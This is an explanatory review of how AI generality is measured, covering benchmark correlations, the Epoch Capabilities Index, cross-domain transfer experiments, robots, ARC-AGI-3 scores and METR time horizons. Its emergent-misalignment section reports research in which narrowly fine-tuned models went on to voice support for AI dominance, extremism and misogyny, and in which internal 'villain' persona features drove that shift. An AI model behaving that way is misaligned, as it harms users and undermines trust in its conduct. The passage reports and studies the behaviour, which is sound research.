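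Haznitrama and colleagues gave AI models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' combined results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which fits the view that intelligence is one general ability. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. This exception is notable because psychologists regard the puzzles as a classic measure of reasoning in people. However, it involves at most ten models and may reflect trouble reading the images rather than trouble reasoning.

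The correlations depend as much on which models are compared as on which tests are used. All these studies compare language models, which developers build to handle a wide range of requests. Adding narrow systems such as chess programs and AlphaFold would weaken the correlations. A general factor among language models is therefore good evidence that one way of building AI produces broad improvement, but it does not refute Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that a specialized system could beat such a model at any one task.

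High correlations also do not mean that different abilities will reach human level at the same time. Suppose five models score 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 percent on one test and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent on another. The correlation is 1, even though the models are much closer to mastering the first skill than the second. Forecasting AGI from benchmarks therefore also requires knowing how difficult each benchmark is.

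### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, estimates the difficulty of benchmarks and the capability of models together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

- *C* is the model's capability, a single number.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
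- *α* is the benchmark's slope, which is higher if scores rise steeply as capability increases.
- *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent.

A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores.

This lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 50 percent on the hard one. The curve reaches 88 percent at *x* = 2, so the hard benchmark is 2 units more difficult. An old model that scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark is then 2 units less capable than a new model that scores 50 percent on the hard one. Such links are essential because most scores are missing.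 Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI says the index now draws on 41 benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, but they assume it can for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 percent of the variation on average. The index was also compared with a measure outside the 38 benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. It explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. The exceptions suggest specialization. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's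 Gemini models did the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field, and that the index overrates models whose developers have tuned them for the benchmarks. The result also depends on how researchers divide up the tests. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the questions would be the same.

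The zero point and unit of the ECI scale are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each interval depends on the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A straight line on an ECI chart is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than one on a chart of, say, rocket speeds.

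Two AI models fix the scale, and neither corresponds to human ability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds people to the same kind of scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty suits both, and the paper also tries a version with four skill axes. In that version, whether a model has reached human level depends on how much weight each skill gets.

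Even so, the index gives a rough estimate of how far apart milestones will arrive. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 units a year. If two benchmarks differ in difficulty by 1.1 units, the best models should reach 50 percent on them about two years apart. But the rate roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and the same gap would take about three years at the slower rate and 1.6 years at the faster one. Ho and colleagues also think the index probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The index also doesn't cover tasks that have no benchmark, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

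## Whether training in one domain improves performance in others

Scores that rise together on leaderboards can't show whether learning one subject helps with the rest, but an experiment can. Researchers start with one model, train a copy of it on domain A, and test the copy on domain B. They give the same test to a control, an otherwise identical copy that did not train on A. Then

transfer from A to B = copy's score on B − control's score on B

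Transfer is negative when training on A makes a model worse at B.

The choice of control determines what the experiment tests. If the control trains for just as long on something else, the experiment shows whether A is a better use of a fixed amount of training. If the control stops earlier instead, the experiment shows whether A is worth adding, but the copy trained on A has also had more training in total, which may help by itself.

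Improvement in a second domain is stronger evidence of generality when that domain is further from the one the model trained on. A model that trains on French contracts and gets better at Belgian ones has transferred a skill to a similar task, while getting better at chess too would be transfer to a distant one. A model that trained on both contracts and chess may be good at both without any transfer, because its training data covered both.

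### Code in pretraining

Many developers have believed that training on computer code teaches a model to reason. An early experiment, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), seemed to support them. A model trained on text and code did better on most reasoning tasks than one of the same size trained on text alone. However, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen pointed out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) that the first model was trained on about 42 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and the second on only about 26.5 billion.

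Petty and his colleagues trained small models from scratch and varied the share of code. In one set of models, code replaced some of the text, so every model was trained on 132 billion tokens. In the other, they added code to a fixed amount of text and compared the results with text-only models trained on the same total amount of data. They ran each mixture five times from different random starting points.

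Training on code helped models translate English sentences into logical notation. On the harder items of one translation test, the trend line rose by about 15 percentage points as the share of code in the training data went from zero to 100 percent. Code also helped with arithmetic, but it made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, working out what a speaker was implying, and general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has. On the multiple-choice tasks of a broad benchmark, with the total amount of training data fixed, the effects of code varied more from task to task than chance would explain, but the average effect was not statistically significant.

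The benefits of training on code seem to come from its meaning as well as its form. In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage* (2024), researchers shuffled variable names, which kept each program grammatically correct but destroyed the connections between its lines. Models trained on the shuffled programs did badly on every logic task.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, worked on a far larger scale, with a collection of about 10 trillion tokens. They separated pure code, meaning programs without explanations, from pages that mix code with prose. Replacing the pure code with more of everything else produced a model that was better at mathematics. The model trained with pure code scored 14 percent lower on average across the mathematics benchmarks and 47 percent lower on olympiad problems, though it did about equally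 well on school arithmetic. They suggest that earlier studies credited code with gains that came from the mixed pages.

This doesn't mean that training on code makes a model worse at mathematics, because the model trained without code also trained on more mathematics. If a collection is 20 percent code and 10 percent mathematics, removing the code and scaling up the rest raises the share of mathematics to 12.5 percent. The experiment measures the effect of replacing other material with code, which is what a developer with a fixed amount of training data needs to know, but it is weaker evidence about whether the two skills conflict.

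Transfer in the other direction was just as uneven. Adding mathematics at a fixed budget raised scores on one competitive programming benchmark by 37 percent but lowered scores on a test of reasoning about what short programs do by 17 percent. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found a similar split in common-sense reasoning, where models with more code in their training data tended to score lower on physical questions and higher on social ones.

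The clearest case of distant transfer comes from training on data without words. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly change state according to the states of their neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), researchers trained a model on sequences from such grids before training it on text. On a varied set of language tasks, with four attempts at each question, it scored 36.5 percent. A model that skipped the first stage scored 25.9 percent, and one that spent it on ordinary web text scored 29.7 percent. The grids contain no facts about the world, so the gain can't be explained by the first stage having covered the tested material. Perhaps the model learned a reusable way to find the rule behind a sequence. But the model was small and trained on little text, and its advantage might shrink with more text.

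### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Later training gives a sharper test because researchers can start from one finished model and change only the last step. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model, and another by reinforcement, with a reward whenever its final answer was correct. Both copies trained only on the same mathematics problems. Each figure below is an average over four benchmarks.

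| Further training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The other reasoning benchmarks cover science, programming, planning and medicine, and the last column includes conversation and following instructions. (The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, which is the average of the paper's four scores.) Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement also improved elsewhere, while imitation more than halved the average score on the tasks that need little reasoning.

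The planning benchmark inflates the gains in the middle column. The starting model scored 10.7 on it, and both methods raised that to more than 65. Such a large jump from training on mathematics problems suggests that the starting model was partly failing to answer in the expected form. Without the planning benchmark, reinforcement still raises the average from 36.6 to 46.2, but imitation raises it only to 37.5, which is almost no transfer.

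Huan and colleagues think reinforcement does less damage because it changes the model less. Their measurements of the model's internal activity partly support this. On mathematics, imitation shifted that activity more than twice as far as reinforcement did. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 38.2 and 36.9, even though the copy trained by imitation had lost many of its skills and the copy trained by reinforcement had gained some. So the size of the shift can't fully explain why reinforcement does less damage.

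*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also found that transfer came with reinforcement rather than imitation. Models trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements improved on four standard mathematics benchmarks whose problems they had not seen. Because these tasks are similar, the result is better evidence of a difference between the two training methods than of any gain in general reasoning.

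### Which domains help which

Reinforcement learning in one domain could improve a model's performance in others by teaching it new skills or by bringing out skills it already had. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of each. The researchers trained separate copies of a model on each of six domains, using 3,000 examples per domain, and on all six combined. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from another domain. Performance on logic puzzles, tables and simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) improved much less unless the model practised them directly.

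Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three domains are common in pretraining data, so almost any practice at reasoning brings out knowledge the model already has. The other three are rarer, so the model has to learn them. This account fits a later result in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), where reinforcement on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The model had probably learned the mathematics in pretraining. Apparent transfer to a distant domain may therefore come from later training that makes knowledge from pretraining usable.

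Yet the pattern of transfer differs between studies. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used the same six kinds of domain with smaller models. They found that training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Mathematics was also among the domains that helped the others least. These results weaken the claim that simulation needs its own data, and the case for the common practice of using mathematics to teach general reasoning.

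Yang and colleagues use a simple calculation to predict which domains will help one another. A domain's loss measures the model's error there, and its gradient, *g*, is the direction of change to the model's internal values that increases the loss fastest. Training on domain A takes a small step of size *η* against A's gradient. The loss on domain B then changes by about

−*η* × (*g*_A · *g*_B)

where the dot means multiplying the matching components of the two gradients and adding the results. Take a model with only two internal values, a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of (2, 1) for A. If B's gradient is (1, 1), the product is 3 and B's loss falls by 0.3. If B's gradient is (1, −3), the product is −1 and B's loss rises by 0.1. Transfer is therefore positive when both domains call for similar changes. Choosing domains partly by this measure improved average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over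 choosing them only by how much the model was currently learning from each.

Training on one task often brings the largest gains on similar tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a model trained to haggle in one simulated marketplace improved from 0.174 to 0.491 in another. Training it to arrange calendars made it much worse at haggling and at job interviews. *Gym-V* (2026), which covers visual puzzles and games, offers a plausible reason for such losses, which is that training can teach a default strategy that works in one domain but is wrong in another.

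The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on the harder mathematics problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on a competition test than a model trained on a mixture of difficulties, but 9.2 points lower on an easy programming test. Training on all six domains together worked about as well for each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixture contained as many examples from each domain as the separate sets did, so adding the other five at least did no obvious harm.

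### Robots

Robots allow a different test of transfer because the task can stay the same while the body changes. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 22 types of robot and found that a single control program trained on pooled data could use data from some robots to perform better on others. But *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) reports that pooled training often does little better than training on the target robot's data alone.

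Pooling data from different robots can also hurt performance. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), several four-legged robots gained a lot from shared training, but two-legged robots, which had few similar machines in the data, did much worse than when they trained alone. This happened only when many of the recorded movements were poor, not with expert recordings, so the two-legged robots' bodies alone can't explain it.

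Robots can also learn from videos of people, and there is far more video of human hands than of robot arms. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a robot model on robot recordings and another on those recordings plus videos of people. The videos showed something missing from the robot recordings, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or eggs being sorted by colour. Adding the videos raised success at tidying a spice rack from 32 to 71 percent, and accuracy at sorting eggs from 57 to 78 percent. The robot could already pick up eggs, and it learned from the videos where to put each one.

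The human videos helped only if the model had already trained on a wide range of robot tasks and scenes. They did not help with no such pretraining, or with a quarter of the full variety. Two later studies also found that human video helps. In *EWAM* (2026), pretraining on human video raised success on a new robot from 36.2 to 66.9 percent with the same amount of robot training. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that 10 to 20 minutes of video raised average progress on unfamiliar tasks from 38.3 to 54.3 percent.

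Kareer and colleagues' result is impressive as transfer between bodies, but the videos showed the same tasks that the robot later had to do, so it does not show that sorting eggs would help a robot make coffee. The result still suggests that experiments on narrowly trained models will underestimate how well more broadly trained models transfer.

### Emergent misalignment

Training in one domain can change a model's behavior in others, as well as its skills. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is now called emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) lists support for AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny among the results. Betley's team also ran controls, described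 in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and found no such effect from secure code or from insecure code in an educational setting. The apparent purpose of the answers therefore mattered, since flawed code alone did not cause the change.

To study how misalignment spreads, Askin and colleagues combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They trained a separate model on harmful answers for each of the twelve combinations and tested each model on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write harmful medical summaries. This may be partly because a summary leaves less room for a harmful answer that still makes sense.

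The spread can be surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models behaved badly inside and outside the domain of their training. They converted each rate into a position on a normal curve, where 16 percent becomes −1, 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. The points then fell roughly on a straight line, and models from different families and of different sizes shared it. If the line were

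outside = inside − 1

a model that misbehaved 84 percent of the time inside its domain would do so 50 percent of the time outside it. Changing the speed or length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Training only the later layers of the network, however, kept the unsafe behaviour more confined to its own domain.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the phenomenon but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could become misaligned repeatedly. These results cast more doubt on claims about how lasting the change is than on whether it happens.

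There is also evidence of a shared internal cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it pushed the original model towards misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that strengthening one such pattern could make up to 62 percent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. They could also reverse the effect in misaligned models. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns, they found many stories about villains and domination.

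So the model had probably learned to imitate villains during pretraining, and training on insecure code made it do so more often. This is strong evidence that narrow training can change behaviour broadly. It is weaker evidence about abilities, because a model can act like a villain in almost any answer without learning anything new. Training a model on chemistry can't improve its answers about history as easily.

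### Shared representations and local rules

If models used the same internal machinery for many tasks, improving that machinery would improve performance on all of those tasks. Kareer and colleagues looked for shared machinery by plotting their robot model's internal activity in two dimensions. With little pretraining, the activity for human and robot recordings fell in separate regions. As the pretraining became more varied, the regions merged and human videos became more useful. That these changes happened together suggests that a shared representation makes transfer possible, though better pretraining could also have caused each one separately. The experiments on villainous characters are stronger evidence of cause in their own area, because the researchers changed the internal pattern and the behaviour changed as a result.

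Other researchers have looked inside models and found collections of narrow rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer questions such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. A small set of neurons accounted for most of the effect. One, for instance, responded to subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more likely. The model produced the correct answer, 158, because many such rules each made it slightly more likely, a process similar to tallying cues.

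Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 percent of the most important neurons as simple rules of this kind. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 is no use outside that range, unlike carrying digits, which works on numbers of any length. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation alone, but the rest served at least two, so the rules were partly shared.

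A model's predictions can be excellent without containing a general law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

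*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had discovered this law should have needed few examples. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for different sets of solar systems.

As the no-free-lunch theorems imply, the law a network infers from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on the board game Othello, where the networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. Networks whose bias was closer to a problem's true structure adapted better to new tasks that depended on that structure.

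But these networks had trained on one narrow kind of prediction, which didn't require them to represent force. Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits accurately without Newton's law. A network that had to predict orbits, tides and falling apples might have learned one rule for all three, much as Kareer's robot model merged its representations only after varied training. Local rules in a narrow network are therefore weak evidence that a model as broad as Astra lacks more general ones.

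### What each view predicts

The specialist view predicts that skills compete. Code displacing mathematics at a fixed budget fits this prediction well, as do the losses of the two-legged robots and the local rules for arithmetic. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that tasks with a common structure can help one another, so transfer between two kinds of haggling is consistent with their view. The benefit of cellular automata for language and the success of training on six domains at once are harder for them to explain.

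Generalists, by contrast, expect skills to spread to distant tasks and broad training to produce shared representations. The results from cellular automata and human videos support this view, and those from reinforcement learning on mathematics give it some support. But generalists need to explain why skills so often fail to spread to domains that pretraining neglected. Yudkowsky's idea that different tasks share hidden subproblems is consistent with this if some tasks share far more of them than others, but it is then much less useful for predicting whether training on one particular task will improve another.

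The no-single-target view implies that training in one domain should affect others unevenly, and the results fit. Training on tables improved simulation more than training on mathematics did, and training on mathematics improved one kind of programming while harming another. This is only modest evidence for the view, because almost any uneven set of results would have fitted it. The results better support the view's practical advice, since a forecaster who knows only that a model has improved at mathematics can't yet say whether it will improve at reading tables.

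The abilities in a definition of AGI will arrive close together only if they share structure or each have their own training data. Mathematics, programming and science have plenty of data, so they may advance together even if little transfers between them. Physical work has much less, and when AI can do it may depend on how well robots can learn from videos of people. That ability could improve quickly, because in Kareer and colleagues' experiments the same videos went from useless to valuable as the model's earlier training became more varied.

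## Uneven abilities and unfamiliar tasks

If training on one task helps with others as unevenly as the transfer experiments suggest, a single model should be far better at some things than at others. The strongest models of late 2026 fit that description. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Hong tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

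A model that can solve problems about black holes might fail at office work because it lacks a particular skill or because it is bad at learning what an unfamiliar task requires. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test that kind of learning.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple video games, described in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell, and then sees how the grid has changed. The game waits for the player, so quick reactions don't help.

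A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to find out what each key does, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so the model has to remember what it has learned.

Like the original ARC puzzles, the games are meant to require only very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and fall. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Official scores come from private games, which are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work differently.

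A player who completes a level earns

(*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the player took and *h* is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. Matching *h* earns 100 percent, taking twice as many actions earns 25 percent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 percent. There is a small bonus for beating *h*, but a game's score cannot exceed 100 percent.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent. A model that wins all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent, so a model can win every game and still get a low score.

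The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Somebody can therefore solve each game, but a typical person may not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

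### One model, two scores

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in another.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, so between requests it lost any plans it hadn't written down. In the other, it also kept its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long records instead of cutting them off.

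OpenAI had already found that memory affected the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3 percent on the public games when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves. It scored 38.3 percent when the software kept its reasoning and condensed long records.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that memory made the difference. In the standard setup, which discarded its private reasoning but kept its notes, it scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off, perhaps because it then put more of its thinking into the notes. When its reasoning carried over, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every effort level.

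ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which also lets it compare different companies' models on equal terms. Astra's higher score, 99.9 percent, is a better guide to what customers can do with it, because OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing that score with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard setup. It is fairer to compare Sol's score with Astra's 62.7 percent in the same setup, which is still a large improvement.

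Giving a model memory is different from giving it instructions on how to play a game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer but rules out software built for the test. Such software can make a model look far more adaptable than it is. Researchers at Duke University wrote a program that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one version of a game, but the model still scored 0 on another game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had more consistent success by making models write each game's rules as a program and check that program against what happened. The people who designed this procedure deserve some of the credit for the result.

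Astra also learned quickly. With its reasoning kept, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. But the human median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players.

This measure also doesn't count thinking, so a player who thinks for an hour and then presses one key has used one action. It also leaves out what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would take into account. Astra was more expensive than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

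Newer models have done about as well. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with Faisal's (2026) standard-setup scores for the three newer models, reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall, so even the ranking of the top models depends on how testers handle memory.

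### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A manager deciding what a struggling company should do next has none of these advantages.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Earlier models failed at games that ordinary people can solve, which was good evidence that they lacked this ability. A model that solves the games may still lack it in ways the games don't test.

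A high score on such a test does not require a broad system. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, scored 35.69 percent on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. Skill at those puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, although a less favourable setup might explain part of the gap.

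Developers could also train a model on thousands of imitation games until a new one was almost entirely familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* describes signs that something similar happened with earlier ARC benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the right names for the puzzles' colours, although its instructions gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The private games are harder to prepare for, but outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data to see how unfamiliar they were.

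### Comparing scores on different tests

Astra's other results look much less even. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a benchmark it lists under professional work. One might conclude that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at office tasks.

A benchmark percentage depends on which tasks the test-makers chose. If they doubled the size of AutomationBench by adding only tasks that Astra can do, Astra's score would rise from 41.4 to 70.7 percent without any change in the model. They could also lower its FrontierMath score by adding harder problems.

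Comparing models on the same test is safer. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 9.8 percentage points on FrontierMath and by 10 on AutomationBench, so it was not weaker than Fable 5.1 at office work. But it trailed Fable 5.1 by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar split in Epoch AI's separate indexes for each field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

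These comparisons show how models differ from one another, but not how far any of them is from the breadth of human ability. Most adults would solve almost none of the FrontierMath problems, while many office workers might do well on AutomationBench. Judging whether Astra's abilities are uneven by human standards requires people's results on the same tasks.

### Ten cognitive domains

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI and tried to make that standard measurable. They took a list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores correlate in people.

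Their ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each is worth 10 percent, and a system that reaches the adult standard in all of them scores 100 percent. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both models are now several generations old.

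GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but like GPT-4, it scored zero at storing long-term memories. It could use the information in a conversation, but unlike a new employee, it did not keep learning from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long inputs as a workaround for this weakness, not a fix. They might say the same of the setup that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, since it preserved the model's thoughts only for the length of a game.

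This approach reveals weaknesses in a model that a single benchmark does not. Ilić and Gignac tried and failed to group language models' scores by broad human abilities, which suggests that the list of domains may suit machines less well than people. The equal weights are also a convenience, because nothing in psychology implies that hearing is exactly as important as mathematics.

### How averaging treats a weakness

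Adding up the ten domain scores lets a system's strengths make up for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have something like amnesia. One way to penalize such gaps is to use the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The table compares two invented systems, each scored out of 100 in every domain.

| | Uneven system | Even system |
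|---|---|---|
| Scores | 80 in nine domains, 5 in the tenth | 65 in all ten |
| Arithmetic mean | 72.5 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 60.6 | 65 |

The uneven system has a higher arithmetic mean but a lower geometric mean. If it improved from 5 to 50 in its weakest domain, its arithmetic mean would rise by only 4.5 points, to 77, while its geometric mean would rise by almost 16, to 76.3. A forecaster who used the geometric mean would therefore care most about when the weakest ability improves, and might see a sudden jump where the arithmetic mean rose only slightly.

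Either average can be reasonable, depending on whether someone else can make up for the model's weakness. A company that gives a model the tasks it does well and leaves the rest to people can use something close to the arithmetic mean. But if the model has to do an entire job alone, and every part of the job needs all ten abilities, one weak ability can make the whole job fail.

But the geometric mean is too harsh as a general measure of intelligence. A zero on any one ability makes the whole score zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero despite the large difference between them. A blind person who scored zero for vision would too, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

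### How long a task an AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take human experts, which avoids averaging percentages from different tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The model itself may be much faster or slower than the human expert.

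Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR has people do the tasks to see how long they take, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

chance of success = *σ*(*β* × log₂(*H* / *t*))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50 percent. If *H* is 40 hours and *β* is 0.7, the model has about an 80 percent chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing a 160-hour one. A horizon of one working week is therefore compatible with many failures on tasks that take people a day.

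METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But no model met METR's standard on work that requires judgement and has no easily checked answer.

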